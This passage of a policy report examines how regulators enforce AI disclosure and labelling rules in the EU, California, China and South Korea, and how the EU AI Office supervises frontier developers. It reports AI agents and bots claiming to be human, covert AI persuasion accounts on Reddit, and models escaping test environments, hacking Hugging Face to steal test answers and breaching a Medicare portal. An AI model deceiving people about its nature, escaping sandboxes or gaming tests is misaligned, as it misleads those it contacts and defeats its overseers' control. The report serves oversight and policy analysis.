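Article 50(1) imposes no obligations on the user, whether a tourist or a company with a sales department. But a company whose agent calls customers in the cloned voice of a real person would have to label the deepfake under Article 50(4).

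Agents can also mislead people without being told to. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's staff knew that Claude was an AI, but a hotel receptionist who received a similar offer by email would not.

An authority can test the well-known agents much as it would test image generators. Inspectors subscribe as ordinary customers, tell the agent to email and phone their colleagues, and record whether it says it is AI. They should also try to talk it out of disclosing this. *AB 410* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a test by WIRED of a phone bot from Bland AI. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was AI, but WIRED easily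 got it to claim to be human in a mock call for a dermatology practice.

Violations by agents that inspectors have not bought are much harder to find. Each call or email reaches one person and does not appear on any public page. Recipients often cannot tell whether a caller is an AI. *RealityTest* cites research in which listeners correctly identified AI-generated speech only about 60% of the time. If one call in ten came from an AI and people judged both kinds of caller with that accuracy, only 14% of the callers they took for AI would actually be AI. Asking the caller is not reliable either, since the six speech models in *RealityTest* disclosed that they were AI in 10% to 57% of cases when asked directly.

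A recipient who complains may have only an email signed with a human name as evidence. The authority has to find out which agent wrote it, and if the agent's provider also made the underlying model, the case belongs to the AI Office. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate this division of responsibility and could delay intervention.

Asking a bot whether it is one is little use against fraudsters, who can tell it to pose as a human. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, researchers told three commercial models to keep up a human persona, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the 300 replies disclosed the AI. In such cases the fraud matters much more than the missing notice, and the police are better placed than a market surveillance authority to investigate.

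### AI-run accounts on social media

In the best-documented case of covert AI accounts, University of Zurich researchers ran them on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds, from November 2024 to March 2025. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Some accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. BGR reports that the AI tailored its arguments to each user's Reddit history. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them (Willison, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*).

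Forum members can give an award to a comment that changes their view. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* describes the team's draft paper, which reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones by that measure. The draft also reported that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Some may have suspected it without saying so, as many participants in *RealityTest* would have done.

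The experiment came to light because the researchers told the moderators about it once it was over. Reddit had not known either, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Its spam filters had eventually hidden the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts (404 Media), apparently without alerting anyone to the project behind them. Heise's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* gives the total as 13, probably because 13 accounts were left. Each account had posted only a few dozen comments on average in four months, so volume alone was unlikely to expose it.

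If Article 50 had applied at the time, the experiment might still have been lawful under the AI Act. The Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and the Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. The researchers could also have argued that they had reviewed and sent the comments themselves. The experiment would still have conflicted with research ethics and Reddit's rules, and Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes severe criticism from other academics. A marketing agency using the same method could not rely on the research exclusion, but it would have no reason to contact the moderators afterwards.

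#### Can people tell?

In a Turing test, a judge talks with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Gausen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which large language models passed such a test in extended conversations. Unlike these judges, users of a debate forum usually have no warning that they may be talking to a machine. California's Assembly committee cites a study in which most of the 1,000 participants could not distinguish bots' social media posts from human ones.

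In a survey for *RealityTest*, 63% of 503 people in the UK recalled wondering whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in commercial settings such as customer service. They rarely reported scams or impersonation. *RealityTest* attributes this to the rarity of such cases, but a survey of this kind would also miss successful deceptions.

An authority therefore cannot rely on the public to find covert accounts. It could search for accounts that register together, post at similar hours or promote the same product, but the platforms hold most of that data.

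#### What the platforms' figures are worth

The figures platforms publish on fake accounts are a poor measure of AI bots. Meta estimated that about 3% of its accounts were fake at the end of 2024 and took action against 1.4 billion accounts in that quarter, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee calls them bots, but Meta's category is fake accounts, which can also include accounts that people run by hand. The removal total counts attempts, so one spammer who registers thousands of accounts a day can inflate it. The 3% estimate depends on what Meta recognises as fake, and accounts like those of the Zurich team might well pass as genuine.

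Outside estimates are no more certain. The committee cites estimates that between 25% and 68% of Twitter accounts were bots in 2022. That range is too wide for deciding how many staff an authority needs or whether the problem is growing. The committee also cites researchers who created AI-run accounts on major platforms. The platforms neither detected nor removed them. A regulator could get a reliable detection rate by repeating that test regularly with a known number of accounts, though the rate would apply only to bots built like its own.

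### California's bot law

California has had a law on undisclosed bots since July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to hide that it is a bot, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*. The law applies only if the operator also intends to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Operators who clearly and conspicuously disclose the bot are not liable.

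A prosecutor therefore has to prove what the operator knew and intended. A bot that praises a face cream under a woman's name may be lawful if everything it writes about the cream is true. The law also does not cover a helpdesk bot that claims to be human but sells nothing. An authority enforcing Article 50(1) does not have to prove intent.

There seem to be no publicly known enforcement cases under the 2019 law. Some cases may have been settled quietly, and the law may have encouraged honest companies to add notices, but it also has few means of enforcement. It contains no penalties of its own and no right for individuals to sue. In *Siri, Who Are You* (2018), Davis Wright Tremaine expected the Attorney General to use the state's unfair competition law instead, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A legislative committee estimated that enforcement would cost the state's Department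 of Justice tens of thousands of dollars, which ABTL (2019), an association of trial lawyers, took to mean less than one full-time attorney a year. According to Epiq's *California Online Bot Law*, an earlier version would have required companies to let users report bots, investigate the reports within 72 hours and pass the details to the Attorney General. Lawmakers removed these requirements, which were the law's only system for finding violations.

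The bill the Assembly committee analysed in 2025 would have removed the intent requirement. Any bot that people could mistake for a human would have had to disclose that it was a bot and answer truthfully when asked. City and county lawyers could have enforced the rule alongside the Attorney General. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that such a broad duty would violate free speech. The bill stalled in a Senate committee in August 2025 (LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025)).

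Newer state laws focus on companion chatbots and rely more on private lawsuits. California's took effect in January 2026 and, unlike the 2019 law, lets individuals sue (National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026)). Operators must give notice where a reasonable person could believe they were talking to a human (Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*). Oregon's law sets damages at $1,000 per violation. It and Washington's disclosure law take effect on the same day in January 2027 (Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026)).

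Fixed damages give users a reason to look for violations, which an underfunded prosecutor lacks. But users of companion apps generally know that their companion is an AI, and someone fooled by a covert bot must discover the deception before suing. Litigation has grown instead over what chatbots record. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) counted 30 cases in 2025 in which plaintiffs used wiretap laws against companies with chatbots, up from two in 2021. Kentucky's Attorney General sued the companion app Character.AI in January 2026 under general consumer protection law, over undisclosed risks to users, especially children (The Lyon Firm's *Undisclosed AI Chatbot Lawsuits*).

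### Using consumer law in the EU

EU authorities can also use general consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from misleading consumers about the main characteristics of a product or service. If a dating app used AI-run profiles to flirt with subscribers, a consumer authority could act against the company without using the AI Act, because the app mainly sells the chance to meet real people. The Directive also bans traders from posing as consumers, which covers a cosmetics company whose AI accounts recommend its creams while pretending to be satisfied customers.

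The Directive binds the trader who uses the bot, so a shop that removes its vendor's notice could be liable if customers bought something they otherwise would not have. The Consumer Rights Directive also requires traders to describe a service's main characteristics before the customer signs up. According to the European Commission, these may include the use of AI in a companion app or a coaching service, even if the AI would be obvious in conversation.

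Under consumer law, an authority has to show that a misleading practice was likely to affect a consumer's decision, whereas a missing notice under Article 50(1) is a breach in itself. Consumer law also does not cover political bots, because they sell nothing. But an authority that can enforce both laws could start with the Directive against a covert sales bot, because it would not have to establish who counts as the provider.

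### Evidence from inside

Each kind of bot stops an outside investigator at a different step.

| Situation | Step most likely to fail | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on a company's website | Proving that software wrote the replies, and who removed the notice | Chat logs, system prompt, vendor contract |
| Agent that emails or phones people | Finding the contact at all | Recipients' emails and call recordings |
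| Covert accounts on social media | Finding them, then attributing them to an operator | Insiders, invoices, platform data |

In the first situation, a document request is usually enough. The system prompt shows whether the shop forbade disclosure, and the vendor's bills show how many replies the software wrote. An inspector can also ask the company for its own assessment of Article 50(1). The company in *Engaged AI Governance* needed about two hours to check its chat feature and write up the result, so a firm without an assessment cannot easily claim that one takes too much work. The assessment is only the company's opinion, though, so the inspector should still test the bot.

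Complaints matter most for finding undisclosed agents, because only the recipient and the companies involved have the evidence. One email proves little, but 50 complaints about the same wording from different senders may point to one product. An authority would have to record complaints so that it can find such patterns, and share them with other countries, since an agent can write to hotels in ten member states in one afternoon.

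Covert accounts are the hardest case, and a whistleblower can name their operator, which neither a detector nor a test conversation can do. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. An employee of a marketing agency may know which accounts the agency runs, which client pays for them and which software writes the posts. An authority can then demand the contracts and ask the platform for the account data. But a person who runs 50 accounts alone from home has no colleagues who could report it.

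## China's labelling rules, enforced through platforms

In China, platforms have to look for unlabelled AI content, so the regulator does not need to find every post or account. This duty comes from the Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with three other government bodies in March 2025. The Measures and a mandatory technical standard took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before Article 50. *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in AGORA's English translation, sets duties for generators, platforms, app stores and users.

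### The visible label and the metadata field

In China, the provider of an AI generator must put a visible label on its output wherever the public might otherwise be misled. In the EU, the provider only has to add a machine-readable mark, and the deployer adds the visible label. A Chinese customer can ask for a copy without the label, but the provider must then make clear in its terms that the customer has to label the content, and must keep logs for at least six months.

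The standard, 国家标准化管理委员会's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), sets measurements for the labels:

- On an image, the notice must stand at an edge or corner, in characters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side.
- A video needs a notice of the same size in its opening frames for at least two seconds.
- Audio needs a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".
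- Text needs a notice at the start, at the end or at a suitable point in between.

On a phone video 1,080 pixels wide, the characters must therefore be at least 54 pixels high, which an inspector can check with a screenshot. But a two-second notice covers only 3% of a one-minute video, and anyone who reposts the video can trim off the notice.

The file's metadata must also contain a field with "AIGC" (AI-generated content) in its name. The field records whether AI made the content, which company generated it and the unique number that company gave the item. Platforms add their own name and number. An investigator with an intact file therefore knows which company to ask and about which item.

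The field is easy to remove or forge because the standard leaves both watermarks and digital signatures optional. The Measures ban malicious deletion and forgery, and tools for doing either, but an ordinary screenshot does not keep the field.

### How platforms sort uploads

Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and label AI content according to what they find.

| What the platform finds | What the label tells viewers | Value in the metadata |
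|---|---|---|
| The metadata field identifies the content as AI-made | It is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such field, but the uploader declares AI use | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

It is slightly odd that the metadata counts for more than the uploader's own declaration, which leads only to a "may be" label. Someone can forge the metadata field in a minute, but few people would falsely say they had used AI.

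Users must declare AI content when they post it, and the Measures contain no exemption for private individuals. *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), a favourable account by the state news agency Xinhua, describes a guesthouse owner who posted an AI-made video of his "new Maybach" in August 2025, after which old friends rang to ask for loans. Had he posted it a month later, he would have had to label it, whereas in the EU it would probably be exempt as personal use.

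Xiong writes in *The Label Mandate* that the label on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, is a small, semi-transparent line in the lower left corner.

The "suspected" category is the hardest to enforce. Platforms must label what they detect, but the Measures set no minimum detection rate, so the CAC has to judge for itself whether a platform should have recognised an unmarked fake. By contrast, it can easily show that a platform ignored a metadata field.

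### Campaigns and penalties

On 12 February 2026, the CAC concluded a first batch of cases over missing labels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls it the first major enforcement action disclosed under the rules. In March, regulators told 12 major platforms to test and improve their labelling tools.

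In April the CAC acted against ByteDance, Douyin's owner. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that inspectors found inadequate labelling in a video editor, an app for AI characters and the image and video generator Jimeng. Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and punished the staff responsible. The CAC did not say what the punishments were, according to *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (Chen and Cash, 2026). If one of China's richest technology companies had not complied after almost eight months, many smaller developers probably had not either.

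The campaign totals are much larger. Most are rounded down.

| Reported | Subject | Accounts penalised | Items removed | AI products dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI misuse, before the labelling duty | 3,700 | 960,000 | 3,500 |
| February 2026 | Unlabelled AI content | 13,421 | 543,000 | Not reported |
| May 2026 | Short videos, since January | 68,000 | 520,000 | Not reported |
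| May 2026 | Missing news sources, fiction notices or AI labels | 98,000 | Not reported | Not reported |
| July 2026 | AI misuse, first phase of a new campaign | 26,000 | 6 million | 14,000 |
| September 2026 | AI misuse, second phase | 49,000 | 5.61 million | 2,400 |

Only the February figures mainly concern missing labels, though *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (TechNode, 2026) also lists fabricated stories and impersonation among the violations. The short-video total (Yicai Global, 2026) covers all kinds of misleading and hard-to-verify clips. The 98,000 accounts in *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (Li, 2026) include some that staged scenes of domestic conflict without marking them as fiction. The two May totals may overlap.

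The broad campaigns cover more than labelling, so their totals could include labelled videos. CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) counts illegal or harmful content generally. The 2026 campaign also targets violent videos and harm to minors, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) reports that its first phase removed nine open-source datasets.

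### What the figures leave out

None of these reports includes the number of posts that platforms checked, so they cannot be used to calculate a violation rate. Removals could have increased because there were more violations, because detection improved or because the campaign covered more subjects. The reports also omit how many authentic posts platforms labelled or removed by mistake, how many users objected and how many objections succeeded.

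AI Forensics measured how much AI content on TikTok and Instagram in Europe lacked a label, but no independent researcher appears to have done the same for Chinese platforms. The CAC's cases show that unlabelled content persists, including videos of cooking dogs and of primates protecting cubs from crocodiles, but they don't show how common it is.

An outside audit would help, but its evidence would be incomplete. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling on social media under EU law, could not observe what platforms had deleted or which detection systems they used. Platforms in China delete millions of posts, so a low share of unlabelled content there could result from removal as much as from labelling.

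### Why this takes fewer inspectors

The CAC's notice of 2 September 2026 names ten content platforms, four chatbots and four app stores that had tightened their controls. Fourteen companies run these 18 services. A small team could test all of them regularly, while the platforms check everyone else. For each test, the team would upload one file with the metadata field, one with only a declaration and one with neither.

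Regional regulators supervise the companies in their area. The regulator in Beijing told platforms to update their review systems, the one in Shanghai ordered internal audits, and the one in Zhejiang advised the main platforms one by one. Platforms in Shanghai removed more than 1.74 million AI posts and penalised over 4,200 accounts in about a month, according to MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026). At one minute per post, reviewing that many would take 29,000 hours, slightly more than the hours Germany's Federal Network Agency has budgeted for a year of AI market surveillance.

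Enforcing the rules through platforms simplifies each step. The platform finds the post and can usually link it to a person, because Chinese law requires platforms to verify users' identities. It can add a "suspected" label without proving that AI made the content. It can also delete a post or block an account in minutes, whereas an authority takes months to impose a fine.

App stores have a similar role. Before listing an app, they must ask whether it offers generative AI and, if so, check its labelling documents. These checks reach small and foreign developers, whom a European authority would struggle to fine.

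In the notice, regulators also reported penalties for accounts on WeChat, Weibo and Douyin that promoted software for covert bots, which run accounts and write comments as if they were real people. Sellers have to advertise, which makes them easier to find than the bots their customers run. The notice does not include the number of bots the platforms found.

### What it costs

Suppose a platform receives 10 million authentic uploads a day and its software wrongly flags 0.1% of them, a lower rate than most detectors achieve on images or video. The platform would label 10,000 authentic posts a day as suspected AI. If one of those posts were an eyewitness's video of a police officer hitting someone, the label could do as much damage as deleting the video.

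Platforms have a strong incentive to accept such errors, because the CAC has published penalties for missing labels but apparently none for labelling an authentic post. The Measures forbid harming others through improper labelling but give users no procedure for contesting a label. Voluntary labelling systems often lack one too. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found 13 platforms that label AI content automatically, but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when human-made work is labelled as AI. YouTube has since let uploaders change most of its automatic labels.

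Chinese regulators also use platforms to suppress content they would not allow even with a label. 李 (2026), in *持续整治“AI魔改” 11月清理违规视频近9400条*, reports that platforms removed nearly 9,400 AI-altered videos in November. The broadcasting regulator has a standing programme against AI reworkings of the classic novels, historical and revolutionary drama, and stories about national heroes. In the EU, such a parody would need only a light disclosure.

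In June, the army's media centre announced penalties for accounts that had posted AI spoofs of the defence ministry's spokesperson, according to 香港中通社's *中國處置一批利用AI製作生成涉軍虛假信息賬號* (2026). A February campaign told platforms to remove low-quality AI material along with posts against marriage and having children, according to MLex's *China launches one-month digital clean-up ahead of Lunar New Year* (2026). The CAC can get labels onto posts quickly largely because platforms cannot easily refuse its orders, including removal orders like those in the February campaign.

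### South Korea's lighter version

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires labels but does not require platforms to check uploads. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that the service uses it and mark the output as AI-made, with a clear notice on realistic fakes. People who only use these tools to make content have no labelling duty under the Act.

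The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. This gives companies time to learn the rules, but it also means that the number of fines cannot be used to judge compliance until 2027 at the earliest. The EU's only grace period was four months, for existing generators. The maximum fine is 30 million won, somewhat under €20,000, compared with €15 million or more under Article 50, so a large company could treat it as a minor expense even after the grace period ends.

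### What the EU could copy

The EU could use technical standards or a revised Code of Practice to adopt a common metadata field and minimum label sizes without involving platforms. It should also require signatures, which China leaves optional.

Requiring platforms to check uploads is harder because Article 8 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids any general obligation on platforms to monitor what they store or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. A duty to read a standard mark and display it as a label would probably be compatible with this. The software would check every file, but it would only read the mark the generator added, not assess whether the post is legal. Opponents could reply that checking every upload is general monitoring whatever the purpose, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on this question for AI marks.

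EU copyright law offers some guidance. Since 2019, it has required large sharing platforms to make best efforts to block works that rightholders have identified. The Court of Justice upheld the requirement in 2022 in a case brought by Poland, partly because platforms did not have to block uploads whose illegality they would need to assess independently. Platforms can read a mark without making such an assessment, but they would need to make one to decide whether an unmarked clip is a deepfake.

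The EU could therefore most plausibly copy the first two Chinese categories by requiring the largest platforms to preserve and display marks and to ask uploaders whether they used AI. The Commission can already press for this under the DSA's risk rules, but a binding duty on every large platform would need new legislation. The "suspected" category could remain voluntary, as it is at YouTube. Any such law should include a right to contest a label, because the DSA's complaint rules cover removed or demoted posts but may not cover posts that are only labelled.

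App store checks would also need legislation, but the ban on general monitoring should be less of an obstacle because the checks cover a limited number of products and do not involve users' speech.

The EU could not copy the way Chinese regulators direct platforms. An authority that ordered Instagram to delete lawful parodies would violate freedom of expression under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Meta could challenge the order in court. A duty to verify every user's identity would also face serious privacy objections. Without these powers, a European duty on platforms to label AI content would get many more ordinary AI posts labelled, but it would do much less against people who remove the marks and post anonymously.

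## Supervising frontier AI developers

Most people who post unlabelled deepfakes will probably never hear from a market surveillance authority. It is tempting to conclude that regulators who cannot catch them cannot police advanced AI either. The argument has three premises:

- The same kind of institution enforces both sets of rules.
- That institution is short of staff and expertise in both cases.
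- The facts about advanced AI are harder to establish, because a failed safety test inside a company is less visible than a fake video on a public website.

### Few companies and one regulator

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models. The AI Act calls them models "with systemic risk" and presumes that a model is one if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Under Article 55, their providers must test them, assess and reduce risks such as cyberattacks or loss of human control, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

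Most deepfake cases fail because nobody finds the post or identifies the person behind it. Frontier developers are much easier to find. They must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing a frontier model, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. A developer could fail to do so undetected, since outsiders cannot measure how much computing a training run used, but it could hardly sell one of the world's strongest models in the EU unnoticed.

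The AI Office also does not depend on 27 governments to appoint anyone. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Office's powers over model providers increase in steps. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or its scientific advisers raise an alert (Article 92), and require changes or have the model withdrawn from the market (Article 93). The Commission can also fine providers, up to the same maximum as for large companies that breach Article 50.

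The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out what an evaluation can involve. The Commission can demand a model's weights and source code, access to the servers that host it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding, before opening formal proceedings. National authorities have no comparable rights in most Article 50 cases.

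These powers work less well against models with published weights. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gives the example of Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the AI Office ordered Moonshot to withdraw it, copies people had already downloaded would still work.

### Staff and budget

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. She said most of the unit had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A few weeks later, The Next Web put the unit at 36 people.

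The safety unit shares enforcement with a unit for regulation and compliance. Together they had 71 people in the summer and expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes 38 additional staff, probably largely for the same posts.

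The budget figure is older, from Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which gives €46.5 million for the whole Office. The Office also promotes the use of AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began with £100 million in funding. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical.

The AI Office has far more staff per company than a national authority. If a dozen developers had models with systemic risk, its safety unit would have about three people for each, while the 18 market surveillance posts planned at Germany's Federal Network Agency have to cover thousands of chatbots and apps. But a frontier developer releases several major models a year, and checking one properly takes far more work than checking whether a chatbot discloses that it is a bot.

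Estimates of the staff needed are well above the current number. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units. Pour Demain and Voss both want stricter enforcement, and neither figure seems to be based on a published workload calculation like the German one.

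Money alone would not solve the recruitment problem. Transformer found job advertisements for the Office with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. The Office can hire only EU citizens, and recruitment takes months. Applications to be its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate until July 2026.

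The AI Office can also use outside experts. The European Commission has recruited a Scientific Panel of 60, including non-Europeans such as the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and can appoint its members directly to evaluate a model. It has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with a developer in the past year. This safeguard is sensible, but many people who have tested frontier models gained that experience by working with the developers. Christoph considers the pool of independent evaluators even smaller than the Office's own staff.

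### The first requests for information

On 24 August, the AI Office sent formal requests titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, did not find them simple. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

Accounts differ on who received which questions. A Commission spokesman told MLex that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a Euractiv report, describes copyright questions for the 30 companies and a separate set on security for selected developers. Most likely, all of them received a basic questionnaire and only the frontier developers received the other questions.

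The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said that it had not sent requests to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some. The questions to the frontier developers covered three subjects, as Nemko Digital and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, report:

- **Security:** how the company protects its models and infrastructure, including against theft by people or by other AI systems, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.
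- **External evaluation:** what access outside evaluators get and how the company follows up their recommendations.
- **Monitoring:** how the company tracks the use of a model after release.

An inspector with an ordinary account can test an image generator's marks, but cannot answer any of these questions.

#### Two incidents in the summer

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. They had used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing.

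According to Constantin, who relies on Euronews, both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests in early October. The Office does not appear to have published its reasons, but the questions suggest what was missing. According to Uuk's summary of a November report by the news service Rapporteur, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

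A company's voluntary account of an incident can be accurate and still omit these points, because the company chooses what to describe. A formal request also makes omissions riskier, since the Commission can fine a provider for incomplete or misleading answers.

#### Does the Act cover tests that go wrong?

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act applies to models that escape a test environment. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this put the incidents outside the Act's scope. According to Uuk's summary, a New York Times article calls the Hugging Face breach a murky area for enforcement.

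The opposing argument is that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this argument because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if events before release could not count.

Whether OpenAI can call this testing before release also depends on the model. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale during the test, the argument would be hard to make, though OpenAI could still make it for the other model if that one was unreleased.

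Both incidents also happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine model providers took effect. The Commission would probably have a stronger case over weak safeguards that remained in place after that date than over the original escapes.

#### The position in December

As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the Commission was preparing proceedings and could start them in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

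Even if proceedings open soon, a fine could take years. The Commission would first have to send the company preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. Under the Digital Services Act, it opened its first case against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. That was faster than the Irish data protection authority's 43-month inquiry into TikTok, but slow compared with the pace of the AI industry. OpenAI has already released successors to the model that hacked Hugging Face.

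The AI Office can sometimes change a company's behaviour without a fine. It prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers as a backup. The content of these dialogues is confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how well they work.

### Facts that only the company has

Anyone who comes across a deepfake can report it, but an incident inside an AI company becomes known only if the company discloses it, an employee reports it or a victim notices. After the Hugging Face breach, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The AI Office may have received a confidential report earlier.

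Australia's government took longer to learn of an incident, even though the breached system was its own. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government found out only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

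METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The reason is plausible, but readers cannot check METR's conclusion.

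In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A regulator with only the August report would have had no obvious way to notice this.

In November, the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter on the subject to the heads of EU governments, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims such as those about computing use and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

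The signatories are right about current practice, but the law already allows more. With access to weights, servers and internal tools, evaluators could rerun a company's safety tests and compare the results. The AI Office does not appear to have ordered such an evaluation yet. Before August, when it could only ask for access, it had trouble getting it for some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. It can now compel access, so the main constraint is whether it has enough staff who can use that access.

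The argument from deepfakes therefore does not hold in general, because regulators' difficulty in finding anonymous posters is poor evidence that they cannot supervise a dozen large companies with known addresses. Disputes over watermarks are a closer comparison. In both cases, the regulator knows which company is responsible but lacks some of the evidence, and can more easily prove that a safeguard is missing than that it is inadequate.

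### Reporting, audits and public testing

Governments have three main ways to reduce their dependence on what developers choose to disclose.

#### Incident reporting

Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". Its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

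A reporting deadline gives regulators early notice of events that the company has noticed and considers reportable. The definition of a reportable event can be narrow. California's covers a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach might not have qualified because its direct effects were minor. Even if it had, the report would have gone to officials in California, who are not responsible for warning the Australian government.

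The penalties are also modest. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. The risk of whistleblowing may be a stronger reason for companies to report incidents, since any employee who knows about a concealed incident could disclose it. The AI Office has opened a confidential reporting tool for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

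#### Outside audits

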